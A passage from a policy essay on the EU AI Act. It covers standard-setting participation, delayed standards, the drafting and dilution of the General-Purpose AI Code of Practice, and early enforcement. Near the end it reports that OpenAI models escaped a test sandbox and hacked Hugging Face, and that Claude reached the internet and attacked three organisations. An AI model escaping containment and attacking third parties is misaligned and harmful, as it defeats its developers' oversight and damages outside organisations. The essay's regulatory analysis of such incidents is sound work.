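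Legal scholars still debate whether product-safety law can protect rights at all. The Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026) presents an article by Marion Ho-Dac of Artois University, who is more hopeful than Galvagna. She also sees the Act as a hybrid of product safety and rights protection, but argues that it may create a new "human rights risk-based approach" and proposes ways to put it into practice.

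### Who now takes part

Article 40 requires participants in standard-setting to seek a balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders, but it adds no new categories of funded organisations. All four organisations funded under the existing categories now follow JTC 21's work, although the environmental one is less active. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, which the committee created in January 2023, two months before Galvagna's paper came out. Other participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and the non-profit Algorithm Audit.

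It is disputed whether industry still dominates. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This total gives little indication of civil society's own share, and the Commission gave no response rate. The Commission also argued that companies must play a central part because they have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. That is a good reason to include companies, but it does not show that they should outnumber everyone else.

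The Commission accepts that many of the barriers described in Galvagna's paper remain. Citing its 2025 evaluation of the standards system, it reported that the organisations it funds still struggle with long processes, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills. It pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, not only AI.

Outsiders cannot easily check either side's account. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The inclusiveness group publishes ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but it refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body. The European Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026. Its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*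 (2026) found no maladministration and noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society participation, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

### Late standards and postponed rules

JTC 21 has fallen well behind schedule. The Commission's first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, and a second request moved it to August 2026. In a presentation to national officials (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025), the committee's secretariat blamed the delay on the technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus among different interests, and the large number of experts new to drafting standards. Broader participation may therefore have slowed the work. Filip had told Galvagna that it would, though he thought the benefits were worth it.

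In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure for developing standards. Normally a draft goes out for public comment and then to a formal vote of the national bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes the comment stage can now skip the vote, and the committee will address the comments in the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary. It particularly disadvantages groups outside the committee, because public comment is their main chance to change a text and the first version will not take their comments into account.

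The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have, including documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Galvagna's interviewees predicted procedural standards like this one, but it is weak evidence for her argument because the Act itself requires a management system. Publication alone has no legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must still review a published standard before citing it in the Official Journal.

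The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Digital Omnibus. Recruitment tools, for example, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply instead of 2 August 2026. A tool put on the market before the new deadline will have to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

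## What did the institute say about the Code of Practice, and does its judgement hold?

The Code of Practice fills in details that the AI Act leaves open, including how providers of the most capable models should assess and mitigate systemic risks. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the institute judged it weaker than the first but worth adopting.

### How the Code works

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the Code, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and looked for people without financial interests in the result. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Groups could comment without the years of committee work that had kept many of them out of JTC 21. Model providers also had their own workshops with the drafters.

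The three drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text followed on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the copyright chapter commits signatories to respecting website instructions that exclude automated crawlers, trying to prevent outputs that infringe copyright, and naming a contact for complaints.

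The third chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk. A company that has signed the Code first lists the risks its model could pose and describes how each might lead to harm. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set itself beforehand, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it and assess the model again, or keep the model off the market. The company has to justify its limits to the AI Office, but the Code does not specify how much risk is too much.

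Signing the code is voluntary. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signatories do not get the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

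### The institute's response to the third draft

Gaia Marcus, the institute's director, gave its view in a short statement on its website. She compared models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards "rather than individually certifying each vehicle model built with that engine". The comparison helps explain why a flaw in one model can affect thousands of products, but it is wrong about cars. EU law requires approval for each new type of vehicle as well as for many components. Car regulation is therefore a better precedent for checking both the model and the finished product, which is close to what the institute had proposed in *Safe before sale*.

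Her main complaint was that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft". Fewer risks were in scope, and the whistleblower protections were "seemingly stripped back". She welcomed two other parts of the draft. One would make it harder for providers to excuse themselves from independent external assessment. The other would have them share information with the AI Office before release, although she wanted this mechanism to be "more robust".

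Marcus thought the draft mostly collected practices that companies already followed or had promised to follow under voluntary international agreements. She saw value in turning these practices into one standard for the whole industry, which would also reassure businesses that buy AI products. But she thought that for now the Code would be "a useful compliance tool" and would do little to improve safety. She therefore supported the draft's recommendation of regular updates, including emergency ones.

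She responded to concerns about cost by saying that the safety rules were narrowly targeted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted about 25 models that would fall under the rules, and the drafters expected them to affect 5 to 15 companies at any one time. The only European company in that group, which she did not name, had called the Act workable. Testing, monitoring and transparency would cost a small fraction of what a developer spends on computing power to train such a model. She advised the EU institutions to adopt the experts' work and to be "much more ambitious" in later versions.

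A search found no later statement by the institute on the final Code or the Digital Omnibus.

### Which safeguards survived

The charge of dilution was accurate. The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft required every signatory to assess only four, leaving out AI research and discrimination as separate items. It also dropped the performance indicators that the AI Office could have used to measure compliance, although the drafters said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

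The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that threats to fundamental rights were now in an optional category. The drafters had argued that other rules deal with these threats better, including the Act's provisions on AI systems, the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act. CDT replied that those rules do not cover risks from the models themselves.

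The final Code keeps the same four mandatory risks but partly reverses the change. When signatories list possible risks, they must now also consider public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. A company can still conclude that none of these is a systemic risk for its model, because the Act counts only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Since far weaker models also discriminate, it could argue that discrimination doesn't qualify. CDT had answered this argument with research showing that prejudice against speakers of African American English grew as models became larger, even though the larger models understood the dialect better.

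The whistleblower terms became weaker still. The first draft would have required signatories to set up reporting channels and protect employees who used them. By the third draft, signatories only had to promise not to retaliate against workers who took concerns about systemic risk to the authorities, and to tell workers each year how to do so. The final text lists non-retaliation as one of seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture, so a company could plausibly claim to follow the Code without promising not to retaliate. Marcus's worry was justified, and she would not need the word "seemingly" to describe the final version.

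EU whistleblower law partly makes up for this. The Act extends that law to people who report breaches of the Act, and by December 2025 the Commission had launched a tool for sending such reports directly to the AI Office, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. But because the law protects reports of breaches, employees who believe a model is dangerous and can't point to a broken rule are in a weaker position. Many employees of the American developers also work outside the EU.

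The requirement for external assessment was weakened less. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess a model before release, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more capable or risky than another that has already been assessed or was on sale before the Code came out. This mostly helps minor variants, since a new model that clearly outscores its predecessors would not qualify. The second applies if a company looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could cover many models if evaluators are as scarce as the institute's critics feared in 2023, or if companies offer terms that few evaluators would accept.

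Even without the exceptions, this is much less than the third-party conformity assessment that the institute asked for in 2023. The provider chooses the evaluators, and they cannot stop a release. After release, the Code comes closer to what the institute wanted. Signatories must give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These commitments are a voluntary version of the researcher access and safe harbour that the Act left out, although each company sets the criteria for selecting the evaluators.

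Information sharing before release did not become much more robust. A company that signs the Code must write a report justifying a model's release, but the AI Office need not receive it until the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release. The AI Office learns earlier that a powerful model is coming, because the Act requires companies to notify it of models that reach the threshold. But it may have little time to find a problem in the company's evidence before the public is using the model.

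The final Code is somewhat more than a compliance tool, which is all Marcus said the draft was. Its core resembles the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, in which a company names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. But some of its duties go further. For example, if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must report it to the AI Office within five days, or within two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The Code also requires "state of the art" methods in many places and defines these as going beyond accepted best practice, so its demands should rise as methods improve. However, the companies still do much of the research that determines the state of the art.

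Judging by Bertuzzi's report of April 2026, her figure of 25 models is probably out of date. The estimate of 5 to 15 companies may be less outdated, since one company can release several models in a year. Her argument about cost does not depend on either number. Models above the Act's computing threshold are expensive to train however many there are, and the cost study that Hacker cited in 2023 also supports her argument.

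### Objections to the Code, and who signed it

Industry groups thought the Code was too strict. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's blog, warns that "regulatory overreach" in the third draft would put signatories at a disadvantage. techUK's *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports the complaint that the rules exceeded the scope of the Act and could stifle innovation. techUK, one of the institute's founding partners, adds that the final version tries to address such criticism.

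The complaint has some basis for external evaluation, since Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require outsiders to do it. But the Act's recital 114 mentions independent external testing "as appropriate", so the Code's drafters did not invent the idea. And because the Code is voluntary, a company that objects to a measure can comply with the Act in another way, though it must then persuade the AI Office that its method is adequate.

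Other critics found the third draft too weak. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group that took part in the drafting, wrote that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". The group said providers had to publish little more than their contact details. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, cited the institute's criticism of the narrower range of risks and objected that each provider could decide how to assess them.

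This side also had a legal argument. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights, so a code that made assessing those effects optional arguably narrowed the law it was meant to explain. The final text formally meets this objection, because signatories must at least consider such effects. The drafters' claim that other laws could deal with them has proved only partly right. The Commission has since brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, but Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, points out that this law does not regulate how companies build or train models.

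Most of the leading Western developers signed. By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had committed to signing, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The list published by the European Commission (2025) that August also included Amazon, IBM and Aleph Alpha, which had campaigned against the rules for foundation models in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

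Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has not made the Code's more specific promises, such as free access for outside evaluators. Marcus had hoped the Code would create a level playing field, and one large developer's refusal makes that harder.

### Enforcement since August 2026

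The Commission can now enforce the Act's rules on these models, but *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's first choice, with formal measures in reserve. This approach suits a field in which neither side knows exactly what adequate testing is, but it relies heavily on what the companies disclose.

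These discussions also covered "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety policies, under which a developer may consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already released unsafe ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the AI Office told signatories at a meeting in July to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. The clauses illustrate the difficulty with building on existing practice, because a standard based on them could fall as competition increases. The same meeting covered how to apply the Code's existing measures on monitoring, so a year after publication the AI Office was still interpreting the original text, which had not yet been replaced by the more ambitious version Marcus wanted.

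Breaches in the summer were the first large test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies had signed the Code, which lists isolated test environments, or "sandboxes", among its security measures.

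The breaches support Marcus's view that collecting existing practices would not by itself improve safety much. Sandboxing models was already normal practice, and it failed at two of the leading developers. The breaches do not show that the Code was useless or that a stricter one would have prevented them, since the developers may have carried out a sound rule poorly.

The AI Office's later experience is more direct evidence about relying on companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's questions to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the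 Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their practices since.

Some politicians thought this was too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarises. The unit is only one part of the office, but 40 people cannot independently repeat many of the tests that the largest AI companies run. The institute had asked in 2023 for a regulator on the scale of those for aviation or nuclear power.

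On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The breaches happened during testing, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before release, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over them. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the breaches could nonetheless count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, because it covers systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Code is clearer on this point, since signatories agree to manage risks throughout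 development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's powers. If those lawyers are right, the Commission would have to rely on the companies' promises for the testing stage.

In November, The Future Society and two other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full. They argued in an open letter, also summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.
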